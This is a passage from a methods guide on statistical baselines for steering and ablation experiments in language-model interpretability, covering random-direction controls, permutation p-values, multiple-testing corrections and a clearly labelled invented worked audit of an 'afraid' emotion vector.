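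- Its outcome is a probability, which can't move far once it is near 0 or 1. *SteerCheck* uses a logit difference, which has no such limit.

The first explanation seems the most likely to matter, since it would hide a general disturbance of any size. Nobody has rerun either experiment with the other's design, so we don't know how much each explanation contributes.

Steering within the benchmark limits still did harm. With the settings chosen for the limit of 3 percentage points, accuracy on maths word problems, which the limits didn't cover, fell by an average of 10 points. When a language model scored freely written answers, steering for more hallucination and steering for less both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. A researcher who tested only steering for more hallucination would therefore have reported a success.

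### Vectors for letters

A vector can beat every random baseline and still control something other than the concept. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, using multiple-choice questions about whether a behaviour is socially taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. They extracted vectors from prompts in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters at test time without changing the vectors.

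A vector that represents "expected" should raise the probability of whichever letter now means "expected", while one that represents the letter C should keep raising the probability of C. The table gives both effects as changes in log-probability differences, averaged over four models, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A, B and C at test time | Effect in favour of the original letter | Effect in favour of the intended meaning |
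|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as in extraction) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Over the five reassignments, the effect averaged 3.4 on the original letter and 0.3 on the intended meaning. Testing only with the original letters would have given 4.63 for both. Subtracting the effect of random directions wouldn't have revealed the problem, because random directions don't favour particular letters.

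Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of the vector that causes the letter effect. They computed the gradients of the differences between letter logits and took the few directions that explain most of them. The part of the vector in this subspace accounts for 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest produced 1.0%. Extracting the vector at the end of the description, before the model has seen the answer options, reduced the letter effect from 0.218 to 0.004, measured as a difference in probabilities.

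The result varied by dataset and model. The vectors followed the meaning on a dataset of judgments about everyday actions. On a dataset about logical entailment, Qwen's vectors also followed the meaning, but the other three models' vectors followed the letters. Gao and colleagues recommend testing each vector with reassigned answers rather than assuming either outcome.

Sign flipping wouldn't have caught the problem either, because reversing a pair reverses the letter and the meaning together. Balancing the letters during extraction, as discussed for Braun's datasets, addresses the cause. Testing on free text is another safeguard, though steering can do better or worse there than on multiple choice. With published vectors for two Llama 2 models, refusal steering worked on multiple choice but had no clear effect on free text (−0.13, interval −0.54 to 0.18). Sycophancy steering failed on multiple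 choice (−0.48) but worked on free text (+1.11).

### A single random direction

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, a single random direction caused a drop of roughly 7 percentage points, which changes how the main results for SOCIAL events (changes in the relations between characters) should be interpreted.

| Strength | Direction of steering | Change against no steering | Change against the random direction |
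|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Towards SOCIAL | +17.1 | +23.7 |
| 16 | Away from SOCIAL | −24.4 | −17.8 |
| 32 | Towards SOCIAL | +26.1 | +33.9 |
| 32 | Away from SOCIAL | −32.7 | −24.9 |

Pushing away from SOCIAL works better than pushing towards it when the baseline is no steering, but worse when the baseline is the random direction. The comparison with the random direction is the right one if that direction shows what any disturbance of this size does, but one random direction can't establish that. Another might have lowered the share by 1 point or by 15.

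Part of the general drop may come from the scoring. A story counts as having zero SOCIAL events if the annotating model finds no events in it, and strong steering produces such stories. At strength 32, the model found no events in 7 of 100 stories steered towards SOCIAL. Any direction that damages the writing enough would therefore appear to suppress SOCIAL events.

In a pilot, the researchers also steered Gemma 4 31B, the model in which upcoming events were easiest to predict from the activations. Steering towards SOCIAL and steering away from it both lowered the SOCIAL share at higher strengths, and many stories degenerated. A probe can thus predict a behaviour well even when steering along its direction doesn't control that behaviour. The probe may detect a by-product of the computation that later layers don't use, although a poor choice of layer or strength could also explain the result.

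### Ablation against random directions

In steering, researchers choose how much to change the activation, but in ablation the size of the change depends on the activation's component along the ablated direction. Ablating an isotropic random direction changes the activation very little. With d = 4,096, the component along a random direction is typically 1/64 of the activation's length, or 1.6%. If the activation has a cosine of 0.2 with a concept direction, ablating that direction removes a component about 13 times as large.

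In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) compared removing concept directions with removing random directions for 17 concepts in 29 base models. He measured the final-layer separation between texts with and without the concept as the distance between their mean activations, divided by the typical spread within each group. Removing the concept direction at an earlier layer reduced this separation by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. In each of the 472 combinations of concept and model that he analysed, removing the concept direction reduced separation more than removing any of the ten random directions.

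The ratio of the two reductions is about 2,500 in the median case, but Henry explains that it mostly reflects the model's width, d. The squared overlap between a random direction and any fixed direction averages 1/d, so the baseline reduction shrinks as d grows. Doubling the width roughly doubles the ratio even if the concept direction has exactly the same effect.

Subtracting the difference-in-means direction at the layer and on the texts used to compute it makes the two group means equal there by arithmetic, whatever the texts are about. The 66.3% therefore reflects how much of the gap later layers rebuild, which is about a third. That is worth knowing, but because the gap starts at zero, this direction was almost certain to beat random ones. A stricter baseline would remove an equally large component, for example along a leading principal component or another concept's direction.

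Henry left out the 21 combinations in which ablation didn't reduce the separation. Most of these were in the GPT-2 family, where ablation often increased the separation. "Beats all ten in every case" therefore applies only to the combinations where ablation reduced it.

The choice of layer also needs a baseline. Henry proposed ablating just after a concept's direction stops rotating from layer to layer. This beat ablating at the layer with the greatest separation in 69% of cases. But the proposed layer is usually later, which leaves the model fewer layers to rebuild the separation. Compared with other layers at similar depth, it won in 53% of cases, which is no better than chance. An earlier version of the paper drew the opposite conclusion from a flawed form of this control.

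These results all concern how well activations separate, and Henry hasn't yet run the planned tests of the model's output. The sentiment ablation by Tigges and colleagues did measure behaviour, and there too removing a random direction left accuracy above 99%. Both baselines show that the damage doesn't come from removing just any direction, but neither compares the concept direction with another direction of equal dose.

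### What this means for emotion steering

Sofroniew and colleagues measured large steering effects in their preference experiment. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Against an activity that started with the same rating, its win rate would go from 50% to 77% after the increase, or to 15% after the decrease.

Part of such an effect could come from the disturbance alone. Random directions raised the anti-sycophancy score in *SteerCheck* and lowered the SOCIAL share in the narrative study, so garbling the tokens that describe an activity could plausibly make the activity less attractive. If the two emotions had equal and opposite effects, a general loss of about 45 points plus an emotional effect of about 257 in either direction would produce +212 and −303. This is only an illustration, since "blissful" and "hostile"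 may not be equally strong. But any general loss would account for part of the drop from "hostile", while making the gain from "blissful" more impressive.

Steering with a few hundred random directions at the same off-target KL would measure the general shift in ratings and how much it varies, which matters as much as the average. If random directions typically moved ratings by 20 points either way, that would not cast doubt on either emotion result, but typical shifts of 200 points would cast doubt on both.

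The better evidence is that, across the 35 vectors, how well a vector predicted preference had a correlation of 0.85 with how much it shifted preference. A disturbance common to all 35 can't produce this correlation, because adding the same amount to every effect leaves a correlation unchanged. Unequal doses could make some effects larger than others but wouldn't normally change their sign. If the vectors were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.72 to 0.92. The true uncertainty is larger because much of the variation among emotion vectors lies on one axis from unpleasant to pleasant.

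That axis also limits what steering can show about any one emotion. In *SteerCheck*, directions with a cosine of 0.5 to the concept vector had 85% of its effect, and those with a cosine of 0.9 had 97%. If emotion vectors behave similarly, steering with "afraid" is practically the same as steering with "scared", since their cosine is 0.987 in Hollowell's Gemma vectors, and many unpleasant emotions would lower preference nearly as much as "afraid". But cosines poorly predict effects on other behaviours. When *How Far Can You Steer?* steered one behaviour and measured another, the rank correlation between the vectors' cosine and the transferred effect was only 0.29. The effects of "angry" and "afraid" on a given outcome therefore need to be measured separately.

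The letter problem is less of a concern here because the emotion vectors come from stories, not lettered answers, but leakage still matters. The derivation above also applies to baselines made by shuffling the stories' emotion labels, except that A² becomes the share of the variance between stories that lies along "afraid". If that share is 5%, the cosines between the shuffled vectors and "afraid" have a standard deviation of about 0.22, so roughly one shuffled vector in 12 would have a cosine above 0.3.

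## How many baseline draws, and a test worked from start to finish

If a tested direction beats all B of its baselines, its p-value is 1/(B + 1). This is the smallest p-value the test can give, however large the effect, so B has to be large enough to reach the claimed significance level.

| Baselines | Lowest possible p | Lowest after correcting for three null families | Baselines that may win if p is to stay at or below 0.05 |
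|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.27 | Impossible |
| 19 | 0.050 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.030 | 4 |
| 320 | 0.0031 | 0.0093 | 15 |
| 999 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 49 |

Henry used ten random directions in his ablation study, so no single concept could reach significance at the 0.05 level, as he acknowledges. He relies instead on the concept direction outperforming the random directions in every combination he analysed.

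A test with just enough baselines to reach the threshold is also more likely to miss a real effect. Suppose 1% of all random directions would do at least as well as the tested one. With 19 baselines, the tested direction must beat all of them to reach p = 0.05, which happens 83% of the time. With 99, up to four can beat it, and it passes 99.7% of the time.

The added 1 in the formula counts the tested direction as one of the draws, because under the null hypothesis that direction is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) works out what happens without the added 1. With 20 baselines, a direction that beats at least 19 of them would get a p-value of 0.05 or less, and a meaningless direction does that 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. The error gets worse with many tests. If researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000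 shuffles each, about 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero by chance, and correcting for multiple tests leaves those zeros unchanged. A scan of 3,072 head projections with 1,000 draws would produce about three such zeros.

The number of distinct shuffles also limits how small the p-value can be for paired texts. Six pairs have only 2⁶ = 64 sign patterns, so their p-value can't go below 1/64, or about 0.016.

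### Correcting for several tests

If there are no real effects, 20 tests at the 0.05 level will produce one false positive on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match.

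Luo and colleagues wanted to compare their sycophancy vector with three null families at the 0.01 level. Their first run had 100 draws per family, so the smallest possible Holm-corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, and the run could not have passed. They moved to 320 draws, which lowered that minimum to 3/321, or 0.0093. With 320 draws, a family whose p-value Holm multiplies by three fails if even one baseline matches the vector.

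Researchers need that correction if they want to report each family as a separate finding. If they claim only that the vector beats all three, each test can use the full threshold, because requiring more passes makes a false overall pass less likely.

Searches over concepts or heads need far more draws. Testing 171 emotions at 0.05 with a Bonferroni correction requires p ≤ 0.05/171 for each, so each emotion needs at least 3,419 baselines. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads with three projections each, so testing them all takes 3,072 tests, and each test needs at least 61,439 baselines.

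### Putting every baseline through the same search

The max-statistic method needs fewer draws. A search produces a false positive only if its highest score passes the threshold, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on brain imaging, points out. So it's enough to know how high the best score gets by chance. For the head scan, the method works like this:

1. Compute all 3,072 gains for "afraid".
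2. Draw a baseline direction, compute all 3,072 gains for it too, and keep only the largest.
3. Repeat this 999 times, which gives 999 maxima.
4. For each head, count the maxima that are at least as high as its gain for "afraid", add 1, and divide by 1,000.

If 12 of the 999 maxima reach the top gain for "afraid", its corrected p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013. This p-value needs no further correction, and the test uses 999 random directions instead of 61,439.

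The gains have to be on a common scale before the maximum is taken. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (2014) that this kind of correction needs a statistic with the same distribution in every test. The gains of random directions vary more in heads that read few directions. A gain of 1.35 is almost 6 standard deviations above average in a head that reads 128 directions equally, but about 2 in one that reads mainly 20. With raw gains, nearly all the maxima come from heads that read few directions, and an extraordinary gain in another head goes unnoticed. Subtracting each head's average over the baselines and dividing by its standard deviation fixes this.

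For the 171 emotions, one baseline draw reshuffles all the emotion labels, computes the resulting 171 meaningless vectors, and keeps only the best score. With 999 reshuffles, that makes 170,829 vectors, compared with 584,649 for Bonferroni with separate baselines for each emotion. The saving is smaller than for heads, but this method also accounts for the similarity between tests, whereas Bonferroni counts "afraid", "scared" and "frightened" as three tests even though they are almost one.

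The baseline should repeat the search over every analysis choice that could have been made differently. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) studied 192 heads of Google's Gemma 4 31B to see whether those that matter most for tasks such as copying strings of bits also attend strongly to matching words in English sentences. Four such heads were among the top 38 for matching words (p = 0.0013). He then took the best result across three attention measures and three cut-offs for each of 10,000 shuffles, and p rose to 0.0133.

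Even this test omits a fifth head, which was also among the two most important for one of the tasks but ranked 114th of 192 for matching words. Including it makes four successes out of five and raises the simple p-value from 0.0013 to 0.006. The version of the test with the search still uses only the four heads.

Claims about layers are harder to test because the highest score among many heads always stands out, even by chance. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) examined 96 heads in four layers and considered dividing the strongest head's score by the median. A randomly chosen layer still scored 3.46 on this ratio after the heads were shuffled among the layers, so the paper doesn't quote the ratio. For a claim that one layer is special, the sample size is the number of layers, and with four layers a permutation test can't give a p-value below 1/4.

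Heads in the same layer also share their inputs, so they aren't independent observations. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) handles this by shuffling the labels "retrieval head" and "other head" only within each layer.

### Choosing a layer on the test data

Picking the best of 32 useless layers on the test texts inflates the measured accuracy. It also invalidates the p-value if researchers then score the baselines at that layer alone. If the layers were independent, the chance that at least one exceeds its own baselines' 95th percentile would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%, instead of the intended 5%. If neighbouring layers were so similar that the 32 behaved like 8 independent ones, the chance would still be 34%.

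Adding baselines doesn't help, because the tested direction had 32 attempts and each baseline had one. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or double dipping. Choosing the layer on separate texts fixes it, and so does giving each baseline its own best layer.

*Refit the Probe* also warns that when a probe is 100% accurate at several layers, the measured damage from ablation depends on which of the tied layers the code happens to return. Luo and colleagues decided in advance to use the lowest.

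### More prompts or more directions

A steering result is uncertain because other test prompts might have given a different average, and because other baseline directions might have done better or worse. Testing on more prompts reduces the first uncertainty but does little to reduce the second.

Suppose the true effects of random directions have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the effect of any one direction varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 4. The standard error of one direction's average effect is then 4/√128, or 0.35, with 128 prompts and 0.18 with 512. The standard deviation of the measured baseline effects, which combines both sources of variation, only falls from 0.87 to 0.82, so the tested direction has to stand out from nearly the same distribution. Drawing more baseline directions locates the tails of that distribution more precisely but doesn't narrow it either.

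Mixing up the two is a form of pseudoreplication, which means treating dependent observations as independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. In steering, it happens when a researcher runs five random directions on 100 prompts each and counts the results as 500 independent baseline measurements. With the numbers above and different prompts for each direction, the standard error of the baseline average is about 0.40, because there are only five directions. Treating the 500 measurements as independent gives 0.18.

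Five random directions can be enough to show that a large effect doesn't depend on which direction was drawn. Gao and colleagues repeated their letter-steering analysis against each of five random vectors. With the original letters, the standardized effect ranged from 4.84 to 5.06. With the meanings reversed, it ranged from −0.17 to 0.18, so its sign depended on the random vector. Five draws also can't produce a p-value below 1/6.

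It makes sense to report both kinds of uncertainty separately: an interval from resampling the prompts, and a p-value from the baseline directions.

### Planting a direction to measure power

A negative result is hard to interpret without an estimate of the test's power, which is its probability of detecting an effect that exists. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered medical models that classify pneumonia on chest X-rays and compared the selected vectors with 20 random ones. For one model, CheXOne, the effects of all three selected vectors fell within or near the range of the random ones. The selected vectors may have had no specific effect, or the test, with 20 draws and that set of X-rays, may have lacked the power to detect one.

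Researchers can find out by planting directions whose quality they know. For their directions with a known cosine to the behaviour gradient, Luo and colleagues took ĝ, the unit vector along the gradient of the behaviour score, and a random unit vector n̂ perpendicular to it, and built

v(t) = t ĝ + √(1 − t²) n̂

This vector has a cosine of exactly t with the gradient. For t = 0.2, it is 0.2 ĝ + 0.98 n̂. They planted four directions at each of seven values of t, from 0.02 to 0.20, and matched their off-target KL. A value of t counted as detected if at least three of its four directions exceeded the 95th percentile of all three null families.

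Only the planted directions at t = 0.20 passed. The sycophancy vector has a cosine of 0.15 with the gradient, and the planted directions at 0.15 failed. This version of the test would therefore often have missed a direction as good as the one under study, largely because the sign-flipped baselines are similar to the tested vector. Against isotropic directions alone, even with a stricter threshold, the planted directions would have started passing at a cosine somewhere between 0.05 and 0.07.

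The procedure measured power only for the average effect, not for the rule about the worst-affected questions, which the vector failed against every family. Adding baselines wouldn't have helped with that rule because, as Luo and colleagues note, going to 999 draws sharpens the p-value without adding test questions.

### An audit of "afraid"

The following example puts the steps together for a model with d = 4,096, 32 layers and 32 heads per layer. **All the numbers in it are invented.**

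A team has stories about eight emotions: afraid, angry, sad, disgusted, calm, happy, proud and bored. There are 100 topics, with four stories for each combination of emotion and topic, and none contains the name of its emotion. The team uses 60 topics to build the vectors, 20 to choose the layer and 20 for the final test. Before running anything, it writes down its pass rules. Every p-value must be at most 0.05, and a vector counts as specific only if it beats the vectors for the other unpleasant emotions as well as the random families.

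**Extraction.** At each layer, the team follows Sofroniew and colleagues' recipe for emotion vectors, with 240 stories per emotion and a mean over eight emotions. The vectors before and after the clean-up have a cosine of 0.88, so the clean-up changed the direction noticeably but didn't replace it. Vectors built from two separate sets of 30 topics have a cosine of 0.90.

On the 20 selection topics, the team measures how well each layer's vector separates "afraid" from "angry", "sad" and "disgusted". Layers 19 to 22 tie at an AUROC of 0.91, so the team picks layer 19, following the rule it wrote down beforehand.

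On the 20 test topics, the AUROC for reading emotion with the layer-19 vector is 0.89. The drop from 0.91 is about what we would expect, since the team chose the layer for its score. The team then builds 999 label-shuffled vectors at the same layer, shuffling the emotions within each topic. The best of them reaches 0.81, so p = 1/1,000. Applying the original method to token embeddings gives 0.74, so the layers add 0.15. Resampling the 20 topics puts that gain between 0.09 and 0.21.

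The team also writes 60 prompts in the style of the Tylenol message. A larger number means more danger in 40 of them and less danger in the other 20. As the number increases, the reading rises in 34 of the 40 and falls in 16 of the 20. If the vector only tracked the size of the number, the reading would have risen in both groups.

**Similarity.** The cosines between "afraid" and the other seven vectors are:

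| Angry | Sad | Disgusted | Bored | Proud | Happy | Calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.18 | −0.22 | −0.31 | −0.48 |

Centring forces the seven cosines to sum to −1, so their average of −0.14 is uninformative. To see whether −0.48 for "calm" is unusual, the team repeats the whole procedure on 999 sets of shuffled labels and records the most negative of the seven cosines each time. It is −0.48 or lower in 21 sets, which gives p = (21 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.022. So calm does seem to be opposite fear in the model. With an isotropic baseline, −0.48 would have been 30 standard deviations from the value expected by chance.

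**Heads.** The vector comes from the output of layer 19, so the team scans the 416 heads and 1,248 projections in the 13 layers after it. The team uses 999 baseline directions that follow the covariance of story activations. It standardizes the gains within each head and projection, then keeps each baseline's maximum standardized gain.

| Projection | Standard deviations above the head's average | Baseline maxima at least as high | Corrected p |
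|---|---|---|---|
| Values, head 7 of layer 24 | 4.9 | 17 | 0.018 |
| Values, head 3 of layer 22 | 4.6 | 38 | 0.039 |
| Queries, head 11 of layer 27 | 4.1 | 118 | 0.119 |

The team then patches the first two heads on real text. Each prompt has a dangerous and a safe version, and the model chooses between a cautious and a risky option. The score is the logit of the cautious option minus that of the risky one, with the option letters balanced, and it is 2.0 higher for the dangerous versions. Copying the two heads' outputs from the dangerous run into the safe run transfers 0.22 of this difference, or 11%. Of the 1,023 other ways to pick one head from layer 22 and one from layer 24, nine transfer at least as much, so p = 10/1,024. The two heads contribute to the difference, but most of it passes through other parts of the model.

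To ablate the "afraid" direction, the team replaces the activations' component along it with its average on neutral text, at every token after layer 19. This shrinks the gap between dangerous and safe versions from 2.0 to 1.4. Of 999 random directions drawn with the activations' covariance, two shrink the gap at least as much, so p = (2 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.003.

The 30% figure measures what one direction contributes to the model's caution, and it is little evidence of how much the model relies on fear as a whole. When the team trains a new probe on the ablated activations, the probe still separates frightening stories from others with an AUROC of 0.88. *Refit the Probe* found the same thing in small models trained to track parity and bracket depth, and in one case a probe's accuracy was 0.987 before the ablation and 0.988 after refitting. In the same paper, removing directions until no linear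 probe beat chance made two pretrained models lose 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, while removing random subspaces of the same size made them lose less than 3%.

**Steering.** The team adds each vector at layer 19 with an off-target KL of 0.05 and measures the change in the same score on 256 new questions. The "afraid" vector raises the score by 1.40, and resampling the questions gives an interval of 1.22 to 1.58.

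| Comparison at the same off-target KL | Effect on caution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 999 isotropic directions | 95th percentile 0.62 | None reaches 1.40, p = 0.001 |
| 999 label-shuffled directions | 95th percentile 1.12 | 14 reach 1.40, p = 0.015 |
| "Angry" | 0.40 | "Afraid" is clearly stronger |
| "Disgusted" | 1.05 | "Afraid" is clearly stronger |
| "Sad" | 1.31 | Difference 0.09, interval −0.07 to 0.25 |

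The fear direction fails the last comparison, because steering with the sadness direction makes the model choose the cautious option about as often. If the team had stopped after the random-direction baselines, it would have reported a fear-specific effect.

Before accepting the failure, the team checks whether the comparison could have detected a real advantage over "sad", whose vector has a cosine of 0.10 with the gradient of the caution score. The team constructs 20 directions with a cosine of 0.11 and 20 with a cosine of 0.12, and compares each with "sad" in the same way. Seven of the directions at 0.11 pass, and 18 of those at 0.12 do. So the test would probably have detected a fear vector that pushes towards caution 20% more strongly than the "sad" vector does, but it would usually miss a 10% advantage.

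**Verdict.** The team reaches a different conclusion for each claim.

- *Readable:* supported. At layer 19, the direction separates frightening stories from other unpleasant ones on new topics, much better than shuffled vectors or token embeddings do.
- *Used:* supported, with a modest size. Ablating the direction removes 30% of the model's extra caution in dangerous situations, and two heads that read it carry 11%.
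- *Specific:* not established. The effect on caution doesn't come from an arbitrary disturbance or from unpleasantness in general, since "angry" barely produces it. But "sad" does nearly as well.

The team could look for an outcome on which fear and sadness should differ, such as whether to leave a place immediately or wait. This would require new questions, and the team should report the failed comparison alongside the new one, because trying outcomes until one works is another search.

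### What to report

- The exact claim, with the model, layer, tokens and kind of text it covers.
- Which data built the direction, which data chose the layer and other settings, and which data only tested it.
- The null families, how the baselines were drawn, the number of draws, and how many did at least as well as the tested direction.
- The number of concepts, layers, heads and outcomes in the search, and whether the baselines went through the same search.
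- For steering, the dose and how the baselines were matched to it.
- The distribution of cosines between the baselines and the tested direction.
- The uncertainty over test prompts, separately from the p-value over directions.
- The result for the most similar other concept, chosen in advance.
- For any negative result, the weakest planted direction that the test detects reliably.
- Every test that was run, including the ones that failed.
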